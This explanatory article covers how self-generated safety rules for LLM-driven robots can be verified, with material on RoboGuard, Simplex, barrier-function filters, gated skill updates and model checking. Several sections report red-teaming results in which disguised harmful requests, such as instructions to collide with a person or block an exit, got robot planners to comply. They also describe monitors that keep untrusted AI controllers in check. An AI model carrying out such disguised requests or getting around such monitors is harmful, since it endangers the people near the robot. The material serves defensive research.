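# Verifying safety rules that a deployed robot writes for itself

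## What it means for a robot to write its own safety rules

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language usually have a planner, which is software that turns an instruction into a sequence of actions. The planner is often a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The sequence must obey a set of safety rules. Engineers normally write these rules before the robot is released, and assessors base their judgment of the robot partly on them. Several research groups have now built systems in which the robot's own software writes some of the rules, either only for the current scene or permanently.

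When a robot writes its own safety rules, it creates a problem for whoever approved it, because the assessment covered only the rules that existed at the time. If the robot has forty more rules a year later, someone has to work out whether the original verdict still applies. Most of the evidence that could help comes from laboratories and simulators rather than from deployed robots.

### The planner and its rules

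A planner's set of actions can be quite small. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) used a planner that could do little more than send a wheeled robot to a place, map the surroundings, inspect an object, answer a question or ask for clarification. Its map was a graph of the regions the robot could reach and the objects it had recognised, and it grew as the robot explored.

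Safety rules can act on a robot's plan or on its movement. A guard is deterministic code that blocks an action when it breaks a rule. A safety filter is a controller, closer to the motors, that changes a motion command as little as possible to keep the robot within safe states. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, counts "specified constraint violation" as a separate safety failure, alongside physical harm, object damage and states from which the robot cannot recover. By that definition, a robot that breaks a written rule has failed even if nobody gets hurt, so it matters who writes the rules.

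Take a hospital delivery robot, invented for the purpose but close to machines already in service. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. The invented robot left the factory with two rules:

- B1: travel at no more than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person.
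- B2: never stand in front of an emergency exit.

Robot makers do worry about things like B2. In IO+'s *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026), the chief executive of Ambyon, a Dutch company with delivery robots in four hospitals, says that his robot anticipates traffic and so avoids stopping in the middle of a doorway, which he says other systems still do. (That is a manufacturer's claim about its own product.)

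One afternoon the invented robot passes a visitor at 0.5 metres per second with 60 centimetres to spare. The visitor steps back, and the robot brakes just in time. It has broken neither B1 nor B2. Afterwards its planner writes a third rule and stores it:

- G1: keep 1.5 metres from every person.

B1 and B2 are the base specification, the safety rules the robot had when it passed its assessment and went on sale. G1 is a generated rule, a safety rule that the robot's software wrote after release. The constraint set is all the safety rules the robot has at a given time, in this case B1, B2 and G1.

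The enforced set is the part of the constraint set that the software actually applies to the present task and scene. In an empty corridor with no exit, the enforced set may contain no rules. When a porter comes round the corner, the software adds B1 and G1 to it. If C is the constraint set at some moment and S is the enforced set, then S ⊆ C. The difference between the two sets matters because a rule can protect people only if the software applies it.

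*CSF* (2026), a study of safety filtering for robot motion, includes a hardware test in which the enforced set changed mid-action. A Unitree G1 humanoid began a punch or kick aimed at an object, and then a person walked into view. The updated list of things in the scene activated a rule protecting people, and the software replaced the rest of the strike with a safe continuation. The enforced set grew even though no new rule had been added to the constraint set.

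### Why a fixed list misses some hazards

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that anyone can write all of a robot's safety rules in advance. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, they describe everyday safety constraints as "hard to exhaustively enumerate". For example, a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, and a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts. Whether an action is right also depends on the setting. Picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be right for a demolition robot but is plainly wrong for a robot butler clearing the dishes. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need them to work among people all day.

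*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats many household hazards as a combination of the state of the scene and the action the robot is about to take. For example, a fragile object on a countertop is harmless until the robot plans to wipe the countertop. A list of forbidden states or a list of forbidden actions would miss this hazard, because the state and the action are each harmless alone. The paper separately covers hazards such as a running tap, which persist whatever the robot intends and which it must deal with before the task ends.

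Careful drafting improves a fixed list of safety rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) uses conditional rules such as "never touch a person while holding a knife", where a cruder list would ban touching people altogether. Sima and colleagues go further and write rules about categories, so one rule about flammable things next to heat sources covers many pairs of objects. Such a list covers many cases its writers didn't have in mind, but only those that fall within their categories.

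Some evidence also supports fixed rules. *2.6 Handling change during operation*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, describes a manufacturing robot demonstrator whose fixed safety rules, once correctly built in, held in all working conditions, including ones the original analysis had not considered, but made the system less efficient. That system tracks measured points of interest, and a rule about measured positions is probably less likely to miss a hazard than a rule about which objects are dangerous together. B1 has the same advantage because it applies to any person in any corridor. But the base specification does not cover a drip line stretched between a patient and a stand, because the line is neither a person nor an exit.

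### Three kinds of change

"The robot writes its own rules" can mean quite different things, and they carry different risks.

In the mildest case, the robot writes a temporary rule for one scene. Ravichandran and colleagues gave their guardrail, RoboGuard, three general rules from the system's designer: respect privacy, do not harm people, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model kept separate from user input turns these into specific prohibitions for the current map. In a test on the physical robot, an operator instructed the planner to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the software generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, it produced a rule against driving towards that person. Such a rule comes from the designer's rules and the map, and it applies only while the scene lasts. *Safe Task Completion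 via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* describes a similar method, but one that generates the scene's rules before the software reads the user's instruction, so the wording of a request cannot affect them.

G1, by contrast, is a lasting addition that will still be in place next week, in a different ward, with different people. The Constraint Space system in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works this way, using a set union to add to its existing constraints any new rules that the software identified and a reviewing model passed. *RoboSafe* (2025) is a second research example, a guardrail that updates a long-term memory of safety knowledge from its record of recent steps. Some systems with "self-evolving" in their titles do not belong here. Sima and colleagues, for example, compile their safety rules offline, and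 only the robot's skills for dealing with the hazards those rules flag change during use.

Amendment changes an existing rule, and retirement deletes one. Sermanet and colleagues automated amendment by having a language model invent a situation that breaks a rule, write an amendment to handle it, and repeat until it can find no more such situations. In their example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Read strictly, this prohibits life-saving surgery, so the loop adds a clause about minimising harm. The amended law permits something the original prohibited, whereas adding rules by set union never loosens a rule already in the set.

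Amendment raised one machine-written constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6% on Sermanet and colleagues' own benchmark. The benchmark scores answers to questions about scenes, so the result is little evidence of how a robot with the amended rules would behave. They also did the work offline, and they write that "Humans have the final say" and that the constitutions are for research only.

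*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a household version of amendment, in which software revises a list of trigger-and-action rules using the day's video and human feedback. It adds a rule when a person does a job the robot could have taken over, and rewrites a rule whose trigger looks too rigid or too loose. These rules are about being helpful, so a bad revision does little harm, but the same mechanism applied to G1 might cut 1.5 metres to 1 metre after an uneventful week.

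The effect of deleting a rule also depends on which rule it is. If the hospital robot deletes G1, it returns to its base specification, but deleting B1 leaves it in a configuration that nobody has assessed.

### Reading a rule in temporal logic

English is a poor medium for automatic checking, so many of these systems translate rules into temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. The common variety, linear temporal logic, treats the robot's behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step certain basic statements are true or false, for example "a person is near" or "the robot is slow". A few symbols connect them:

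| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G` | always (at every step from now on) |
| `F` | eventually (now or at some later step) |
| `!` | not |
| `&` | and |
| `->` | implies (if the first part holds, so must the second) |

"Always (person near implies slow)" becomes `G(person_near -> slow)`. The implication fails only when a person is near and the robot is not slow, so it holds at any speed when nobody is near. Suppose the hospital robot moves at 1.2 metres per second in an empty corridor, then at 0.4 with a nurse 1.8 metres away, then at 0.7 with the nurse 1.5 metres away. The first two steps satisfy B1, but the third breaks it, and the whole sequence fails because `G` requires the implication to hold at every step.

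The three hospital rules then look like this:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| B1 | `G(person_within_2m -> speed_at_most_0.5)` |
| B2 | `G(!(at_exit & stopped))` |
| G1 | `G(!person_within_1.5m)` |

B2 could have been translated differently. For rules about blocking or obstructing a place, Ravichandran and colleagues tell their language model to use the pattern `G(goto(a) -> F(!goto(a)))`, which means that whenever the robot goes to place a, it must go elsewhere at some later step. This is a reasonable translation of "do not block", but it lets the robot pause at the exit as long as the plan eventually moves it on, and `F` sets no deadline in seconds. The formula in the table forbids even a brief stop. An English speaker might accept either translation, but the robot would behave differently under each.

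Once a rule is written as a formula, software can check a plan against it mechanically. RoboGuard converts the combined formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, and feeds it the plan one step at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. If not, the software substitutes behaviour that satisfies the safety formula.

### Verification and validation

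Verification means showing that a rule, plan or system satisfies a stated specification. Validation is the separate task of checking that the specification itself matches what people need.

RoboGuard shows that a robot can follow its generated safety rules and still act unsafely. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its enforcement step always produces a plan that satisfies the generated safety formula, whatever the planner proposed. In simulations that used an automated method to provoke bad behaviour, the planner carried out 92.3% of harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Since the proof rules out failures in the enforcement step, the team traces the remaining harmful actions to the stage before it, where the language model wrote a wrong rule or missed one. For example, some scenes required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. If no rule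 mentions the hammer, the enforcement step allows a plan to fetch it for an attacker.

Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results when they grade safety claims. RoboGuard's claims need to be separated in the same way, because its formal guarantee covers only obedience to the rules, while the evidence that the rules are good is experimental. In a simulated office building, the researchers stopped the language model from reasoning step by step before it wrote its rules. Harmful outcomes rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random, even though the enforcement step and its proof were unchanged. On the physical robot, none of 35 harmful requests got through, but the team says it could build harder scenes in simulation.

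For G1, verification might establish that no plan takes the robot within 1.5 metres of anyone. Validation would show that a nurse cannot take a specimen bag from a robot that has to stay out of reach, and perhaps also that G1 and B2 cannot both hold in a crowded corridor.

### Where the practice stands, and who disagrees

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public documentation of a commercial robot that adds lasting safety rules by itself. This is weak evidence that none exists, because manufacturers don't have to publish how their software stores rules. The nearest product feature is in iRobot's app, which recommends a lasting keep-out zone where a robot vacuum repeatedly gets stuck (*What are Keep-Out Zones?*). The app doesn't impose the zone, and its purpose is to keep the vacuum moving rather than to protect anyone.

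The debate over what to do with a rule like G1 is mostly about robots that have yet to reach the market. One camp would keep the certified safety layer fixed and let the robot learn only inside it. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) takes this approach, with a verifiable controller that takes over from the learning one to keep the robot within predetermined safety limits. A second camp would accept G1 only if the software can derive it from rules that people have already approved and can formally check the result. A third would let robots learn lasting rules from experience, provided someone tests each rule against recorded episodes. A fourth treats G1 as a change to the machine's design that needs approval like any other. This position has some legal relevance in Europe, since *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*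 (Mahler, 2024) explains that the new Machinery Regulation covers systems with self-evolving behaviour.

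## The view that the certified safety layer must stay fixed

Functional safety engineers work on control systems whose failure could injure someone. Such an engineer might let the hospital robot write G1, store it and use it when choosing a route, but would not let G1 change the code that stops the wheels. On this view, learning software may advise the robot, but the certified layer, which is the part of the control system that assessors examined and approved, must not change.

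The attraction for an assessor is easy to see. If the certified layer is the same on the robot's four-hundredth day as on its first, the verdict on that layer still stands, however many rules the planner has collected in the meantime. (The verdict does assume that the brakes, the load and the floor are still what they were.)

### Why the layer should be separate

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that warehouse vehicles, which may weigh 3,000 pounds and move among workers, need a separate safety layer that checks distances, speed limits and sensor thresholds using defined logic. AI can plan the route and learn from repeated trips. But the function that stops the vehicle has to work when the navigation model has misread the scene, so it can't depend on that model's reading. The article is an opinion piece and offers no test data.

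*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a 2023 white paper by Omron engineers Atsushi Oshiro and Josep Plassa, makes a more technical argument based on a common way of detecting faults, which is to run two copies of a controller on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the code is deterministic, a disagreement means that something has broken. But two copies of an AI system whose outputs vary by chance can disagree when both are working properly, so a disagreement doesn't show that there is a fault.

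Their other argument is that functional-safety calculations assume a part's chance of failing stays constant through its working life, but an AI system's error rate changes with its surroundings, because it depends on how closely current inputs resemble the training data. A good test score therefore measures the error rate only at the time of the test. Oshiro and Plassa conclude that AI belongs only in the parts of a robot that have no safety function. Plassa markets safety products for Omron, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

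The point about disagreeing copies is the weaker of the two, because many trained networks give the same output for the same input when run without added randomness. Both arguments are weak against G1 as running code. "Keep 1.5 metres from every person" is a deterministic rule, and two computers with the same measurements will give the same answer about whether the robot has broken it. But the process that wrote the rule can vary. The same language model might produce a different rule from the same near miss tomorrow, and its error rate might be very different in a children's ward than in a corridor. The Omron argument is therefore a reason to keep the rule-writer out of the certified layer, but it leaves open whether a finished rule could be admitted after some check.

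### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the standard design for keeping a trusted layer under untrusted software, is about thirty years old. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to upgrade control software safely while it was in use, even when the new modules contained errors. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated the design on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. G1 is also new software added to a machine already in use.

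Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that somebody has. In each control cycle, perhaps a tenth of a second long, it goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, a language-model planner with a motion controller underneath, or a human pilot.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine will be in one cycle later if it carries out that command.
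3. If the predicted state lies inside a safe set, the decision logic passes the command on unaltered.
4. If the predicted state lies outside the safe set, the decision logic sends the trusted fallback's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching condition as a formula. With `u_des` for the desired command, `u_b` for the backup command and `C_S` for the safe set, it comes to this:

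```
u_act = u_des   if the predicted next state is in C_S
u_act = u_b     otherwise
```

The safe set must contain only states from which the fallback can still rescue the robot. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can save it, so that state must be outside the set. In control engineering, a controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it reliably brings the robot back.

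Simplex needs proofs only for the fallback, the monitor and the switch. This matters because formally verifying all the control software in a machine is often impractical, as Bak (2009) points out in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. Sha restated the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

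Runtime assurance is the broader name for designs that monitor a running system and intervene before it breaks a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, uses the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance with aircraft functions too complex to certify by the usual route.

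Later versions relax parts of the original design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks keep a group of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) covers machines with several controllers, using contracts in which each component guarantees certain behaviour if stated assumptions about the others hold. The definition of safety and the code that checks it stay fixed in all of these designs.

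In a Simplex version of the hospital robot, G1 would sit with the planner on the untrusted side. Suppose G1 is a bad rule and makes the robot swerve away from one visitor towards another. The monitor applies B1 to the swerve, as it would to any other motion, and slows the robot down. However, nothing guarantees that the robot will follow G1. If the planner breaks the rule and passes the visitor at 60 centimetres again, the certified layer will not prevent it, just as it did not the first time.

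The design also needs a safe fallback, which for a wheeled robot is usually to stop. EHS Today notes that a warehouse vehicle stops and stays stopped when it loses power, while a two-legged robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over wherever it is.

### How a safety filter corrects a command

A Simplex switch either passes the planner's command through or replaces it with the fallback's. A safety filter makes a smaller correction to the command. It needs a function `h(x)` of the robot's state `x` that is negative exactly when the robot is unsafe, so the safe set is every state with `h(x) ≥ 0`.

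Keeping `h` above zero means controlling how fast it falls. The filter therefore imposes the barrier condition, in which α is a positive number that the designer chooses:

```
dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)
```

When `h` is large, the robot is far from danger and the condition lets `h` fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with `h` and reaches zero at `h = 0`. If the condition holds at every moment, `h` at time t is at least `h(0)e^(−αt)`. This bound is never negative if the robot starts safe, so the robot stays safe. If some available command always meets the condition, `h` is called a control barrier function.

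In each cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

```
choose u to minimise  (u − u_des)²
subject to            dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)
```

A planner's command that already meets the condition goes through unchanged. For most robots, `dh/dt` depends linearly on the command, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a parked trolley. It can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and its designers want it to stop at least half a metre short. Let `d` be the gap and `v` the speed. The robot needs `v²/2` metres to stop, so a sensible choice is:

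```
h = d − 0.5 − v²/2
```

This is the distance left over after a full stop and the half-metre margin. The gap shrinks at rate `v`, and the speed changes at rate `a`, the commanded acceleration, so `dh/dt = −v(1 + a)`. With α set to 1 per second and `v` equal to 1, the barrier condition reduces to `a ≤ h − 1`. The planner, which hasn't detected the trolley, keeps outputting a gentle acceleration of 0.3. The table gives the filter's output at four distances, with the robot moving at 1 metre per second in each case.

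| Gap to trolley (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

At 3 metres from the trolley, the robot follows the planner's command unchanged. At 2 metres, it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1 metre, it must brake at full force, and it stops exactly half a metre from the trolley. A Simplex switch with the same safe set and ten cycles a second would pass the planner's command until the gap was about 1.1 metres, then brake at full force.

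Leaving speed out of `h` would break the guarantee. With `h = d − 0.5`, a robot 60 centimetres from the trolley at full speed would count as safe, although no available command could keep it safe. Even with a well-chosen `h`, a second rule may apply at the same time and leave no command that satisfies both.

Safety filters introduce chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth, while a Simplex system can be only as permissive as its fallback's certified region allows (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). A cautious proof gives a small region, so the robot repeatedly switches to its fallback when it doesn't need to.

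### A robot that may rewrite only its skills

The examples so far protect the certified layer from a bad motion command. A robot that edits its own software also needs protection from a bad edit. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenETA, an open-source system for controlling robot arms with a language model. OpenETA divides its software into tools, which are fixed functions such as "move the gripper here", and skills, which are written advice to the model on how to reason, check and recover. The model may propose changes to a skill, but it can't rewrite the tools, the controllers or the safety rules. A skill can move the arm only by calling a tool, and the surrounding software checks each call first.

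A proposed update `u` takes effect only if it passes four gates:

```
Promote(u) = D(u) and Q(u) and R(u) and H(u)
```

`D` is a deterministic check that the update breaks none of the fixed contracts, and it rejects any update that would bypass a safety check or redefine a tool. `Q` is a review in a separate context from the one that produced the update. For `R`, the software replays the original task with and without the update, and rejects the update if it can't reproduce a success. `H` repeats the comparison on tasks that weren't used to write the update, and rejects it if it brings no measurable gain or causes any new safety or contract violation. Each promoted update has a version number and the information needed to undo it.

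Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of update in simulation, on a set of table-top tasks that involve picking objects up and putting them down. No update passed all four gates. The comparisons came out like this:

| Kind of update | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten advice for the whole task | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Playbook copied from one successful run | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
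| Correction to one stage, first version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Correction to one stage, second version | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

In a further experiment the model revised its advice over three rounds. One run went from no successes in ten tasks to one and back to none, and another went from none to none to three. (The paper's headline result, 117 of 130 tasks solved within five attempts, comes from a separate experiment with a different set of tools and no self-editing.)

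The team reads the outcome as evidence that the gates keep bad updates out. That reading is reasonable, but a gate that rejected everything would have produced the same results. The robot also succeeded in only 8 of 100 attempts at this group of tasks in the team's baseline test, which left little for an update to build on. The experiments can't show whether the gates would accept a good update, or reject one that raised the success rate but introduced a subtle hazard.

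Most of the rejected updates added another visual check or recovery rule, which used up turns and caused timeouts without fixing the original failure. G1 would probably be rejected too, because the final gate requires a gain in task success and G1 makes the robot slower and no better at delivering specimens. A promotion rule written for skills would therefore reject a purely protective rule, even one that prevents an injury. OpenETA avoids the problem by keeping safety rules out of the process, which leaves human engineers to write any new ones.

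### A protected core for humanoids

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for robots that may go on changing for years. Every proposed update would have to pass a series of checks. The change must be small, pass a test in a simulator or a learned model of the world, not weaken a protected set of safety-critical abilities, and still match what the operator wants. A "human envelope" around this process would let people pause the robot's self-modification, return the robot to a known good state, and lock parts such as a validated walking controller or a hard safety rule against any change.

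The envelope is the only one of these protections that still works after an update is installed. For the hospital robot, it would mean that B1 and B2 stay locked while someone can remove G1 and everything written after it. Rollback depends on someone noticing that a rule is bad, and it can't undo injuries that happen before then.

The survey cites, as a reason for concern, research showing that software agents' safety training can wear away as they accumulate memories they wrote themselves, even when the underlying model is strong. For humanoids, though, the protected core is largely a proposal. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that explicitly enforces the rule against losing safety-critical abilities. The last line of defence they describe, SafeFall, also relies on machine learning. It detects when a fall has become unavoidable and hands control to a protective policy trained by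 reinforcement learning. Its developers tested it on a full-sized humanoid that they pulled over with ropes. Such a policy can stay frozen after release, which would satisfy someone who objects only to software that changes, but Oshiro and Plassa object to AI in safety functions whether it changes or not.

The same survey also argues against a fixed layer, saying that the safe set "should be learned and updated rather than fixed once" because a robot's body and surroundings change. In the braking example, if worn brakes can manage only 0.7 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second with a metre to spare will stop 29 centimetres from the trolley instead of 50. The certified code hasn't changed and its proof is still correct, but the proof is about a robot with better brakes. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes the general point that Simplex handles software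 failures well but may stop working when a physical failure changes how the machine responds.

Defenders of a fixed layer can design for the worst brakes they expect and accept a slower robot. Jäger and colleagues offer a compromise for mobile robots that follow a path. Before release, they prepare several trusted controllers and gather data about them. The running software uses that data to work out which states are safe in the current conditions. The safe region changes during operation, but only in ways that follow from this earlier work. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and protected against the mistakes of a controller trained by imitation.

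### The cup and the laptop

The main objection to a fixed layer is that it lacks the information to recognise some hazards. For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of water across a desk, 30 centimetres above an open laptop. A certified layer can measure the arm's speed and its distance from everything on the desk and still detect no problem, because the hazard depends on what the two objects are, and those measurements don't identify them.

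A real accident of the same kind happened in 2018, when, EHS Today reports, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying.

Supporters of a fixed layer usually reply that such hazards should be handled outside it. For the warehouse, the article's answer is a risk assessment of the site before the robot starts work, which a US standard now requires of companies that deploy these machines. This works much better for a building with a stock list than for a home or a hospital ward, where the objects change by the hour.

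Another version of the reply leaves the handling of the cup to the planner, or to an uncertified guard such as RoboGuard, which can use a rule about liquids and electronics. Some researchers go further and turn such rules into limits on the arm's motion. If the uncertified part fails, the laptop gets wet, but the certified layer still keeps the arm from hitting anyone. That risk is reasonable for a laptop, but harder to accept when the cup holds hot coffee and a patient is underneath, or when the robot is about to drive through a drip line, because then only the uncertified part prevents an injury.

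However, putting a rule about drip lines into the certified layer might not help much. The robot would still need a camera and a learned model to recognise the line, and Oshiro and Plassa say nobody can calculate the failure rate of that kind of component.

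## The view that new rules should be derived from approved ones and formally checked

The hospital robot's makers can't list every object a ward might contain, but they could approve a general rule such as "do not harm patients" and let software work out what it requires in each room. In one room, the derived rule might forbid the robot from driving between bed 4 and the stand beside it while a drip line hangs between them.

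Supporters of this approach would accept a generated rule only if it applies an approved general rule to the present scene and is enforced by a formal tool, meaning software that can prove whether a plan obeys a rule. People then approve a few general rules instead of hundreds about particular beds and corridors. The generated rules lapse when the scene changes, so they don't accumulate in the constraint set.

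G1 would fail the first condition. B1 limits speed and B2 concerns exits, and neither implies that the robot should stay 1.5 metres from everyone. To justify G1, the makers would need an approved rule as broad as "do not harm people". Such a rule covers far more hazards than B2 but leaves far more for the software to decide.

### From a general rule to a rule for one room

RoboGuard, the guardrail built by Ravichandran and colleagues, shows how the approach works in practice:

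1. Before release, the designer gives the guardrail its general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object.
2. While the robot works, its mapping software keeps sending the guardrail an updated graph of regions and objects.
3. The actions and the map together fix the basic statements that a rule can use. A robot with one action and two regions has only two: `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`.
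4. A language model, shielded from the user's request, takes the general rules one at a time and writes formulas from these statements, with a reason for each.
5. The software joins the formulas with "and", translates the planner's proposal into the same basic statements, and checks the proposal against the combined formula.

In one example from the paper, the map contained three people, a knife, a hammer, a drill and a doorway. From the rule against harming anyone, the language model derived `G(!goto(ground_21))`, explaining that a person was there and the robot might collide with them. Its other rules barred the robot from inspecting the knife, hammer or drill and required it to leave the doorway after entering. The planner had proposed going to `ground_21`, so the guardrail rejected the plan.

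These rules are only loosely "derived", because "do not harm anyone" does not logically imply a ban on one region of a map. The ban depends on a language model's assessment that the trip was risky, and another model might produce a different assessment. The same example also bans a region named `construction_1`, although the region appears elsewhere as `construction_area_1`. If the map has no region with the shorter name, that ban has no effect.

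The paper describes enforcement as following the planner's proposal as far as safety allows. But the printed algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula in its place, so one unsafe step in a ten-step delivery plan would apparently cause all ten to be discarded.

### Checking one delivery plan

A narrow rule such as B2 leaves less to the language model's judgement. Suppose the map shows an emergency exit opening onto corridor 5. The software turns "never stand in front of an emergency exit" into this scene rule:

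```
G(!(in_corridor_5 & stopped))
```

The robot has to take a specimen to the laboratory by lift, and the lift reports over the hospital network whether its doors are open. The planner proposes:

```
drive to corridor 4
drive to corridor 5
while the lift is shut: wait
drive into the lift
```

This plan can unfold in different ways, depending on the lift. A model checker is a tool that examines all of them. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine and combines that with a model of the surroundings, which here is just a lift that may be open or shut. It then searches every state that the combination can reach. If one of them breaks the rule, the tool returns the steps that lead there, known as a counterexample:

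| Step | Lift | In corridor 5 | Stopped | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to corridor 4 | shut | no | no | yes |
| Drive to corridor 5 | shut | yes | no | yes |
| Wait | shut | yes | yes | no |

When the lift happens to be open, the robot never stops and the plan looks fine, so a dozen trial deliveries might not reveal the fault. Suppose the planner now moves the wait to corridor 4:

```
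drive to corridor 4
while the lift is shut: wait
drive to corridor 5
drive into the lift
```

The model checker accepts this version if its model keeps the lift open until the robot is inside. Acceptance proves that, under this plan, the robot is never stopped in corridor 5 in any run the model allows. The real robot could still stop there, because the lift might shut early or a porter might step out and make the robot brake in front of the exit, and the model includes neither event. The proof also doesn't show that corridor 5 is the only place in front of an exit, or that B2 is a good rule.

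RoboGuard's own pattern for obstruction sets no deadline for leaving, so even the original plan would satisfy it as long as the lift opens at some point.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) place similar limits on the guarantee for *SafeInferCom*, their method for checking and correcting a planner's reasoning while it is still in progress. The guarantee holds only relative to the task description that the checker receives. It does not cover errors in linking that description to the real scene, anything missing from the model, or failures of perception or movement.

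### What the RoboGuard tests measured

Ravichandran and colleagues tested their guardrail mainly against people who want the robot to do harm. They wrote ten versions of a request for each of seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out zone and secretly watching someone. They tried all 70 requests in three simulated settings with randomised maps, giving 210 trials for each way of asking. The table shows the share of requests that the robot carried out.

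| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stated plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, disguised by an automated method | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, disguised with full knowledge of the guardrail's workings | not tested | 5.2% |
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |

On the physical robot, where no harmful request got past the guardrail, disguised ones succeeded every time without it.

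These are large effects, but the planner already refused nearly all the plain requests, so most of the measured benefit is protection against deliberate misuse. The hospital's main worry is an honest mistake, such as a nurse asking for a delivery whose shortest route crosses a drip line. In the test, the harm was always part of the request itself, so the results don't show how often the language model would spot a hazard nobody had mentioned.

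The team also changed the general rules to see whether the method depended on a particular set. A simulated disaster-response robot had to avoid obstructing first responders and keep out of hazardous areas. A construction robot, which has to enter hazardous areas, had to respect privacy and not harm others. The reported rate of harmful behaviour fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, with one unsafe plan accepted, and the robots still did all their harmless tasks. A designer can therefore change the rules without rebuilding the guardrail. However, the team attempted only harms that the rules in force were meant to prevent, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a designer forgets a rule.

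The perfect score on harmless tasks should also be interpreted cautiously, because none of the requests in the main test, such as "Find me a place to sit" and "Is the television broken?", required the robot to approach a person. A hospital robot with a rule like `G(!goto(ground_21))` for every occupied region could never hand a specimen to a nurse. The disaster-response robot did carry out "Go triage the people in the scene", but its designers had left the rule against harming people out of its rule set.

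### Other routes from words to limits

Nobody reviews RoboGuard's scene rules before they take effect. In an earlier system, described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates English prohibitions into temporal logic and an expert checks each formula. For example, "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes `!is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C)`, where `U` means "until". The team relied on earlier research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Once the formulas are approved, the software blocks any action that would break them and sends the planner an explanation, and the planner then tries something else. The team tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with five constraints each, and on a real robot.

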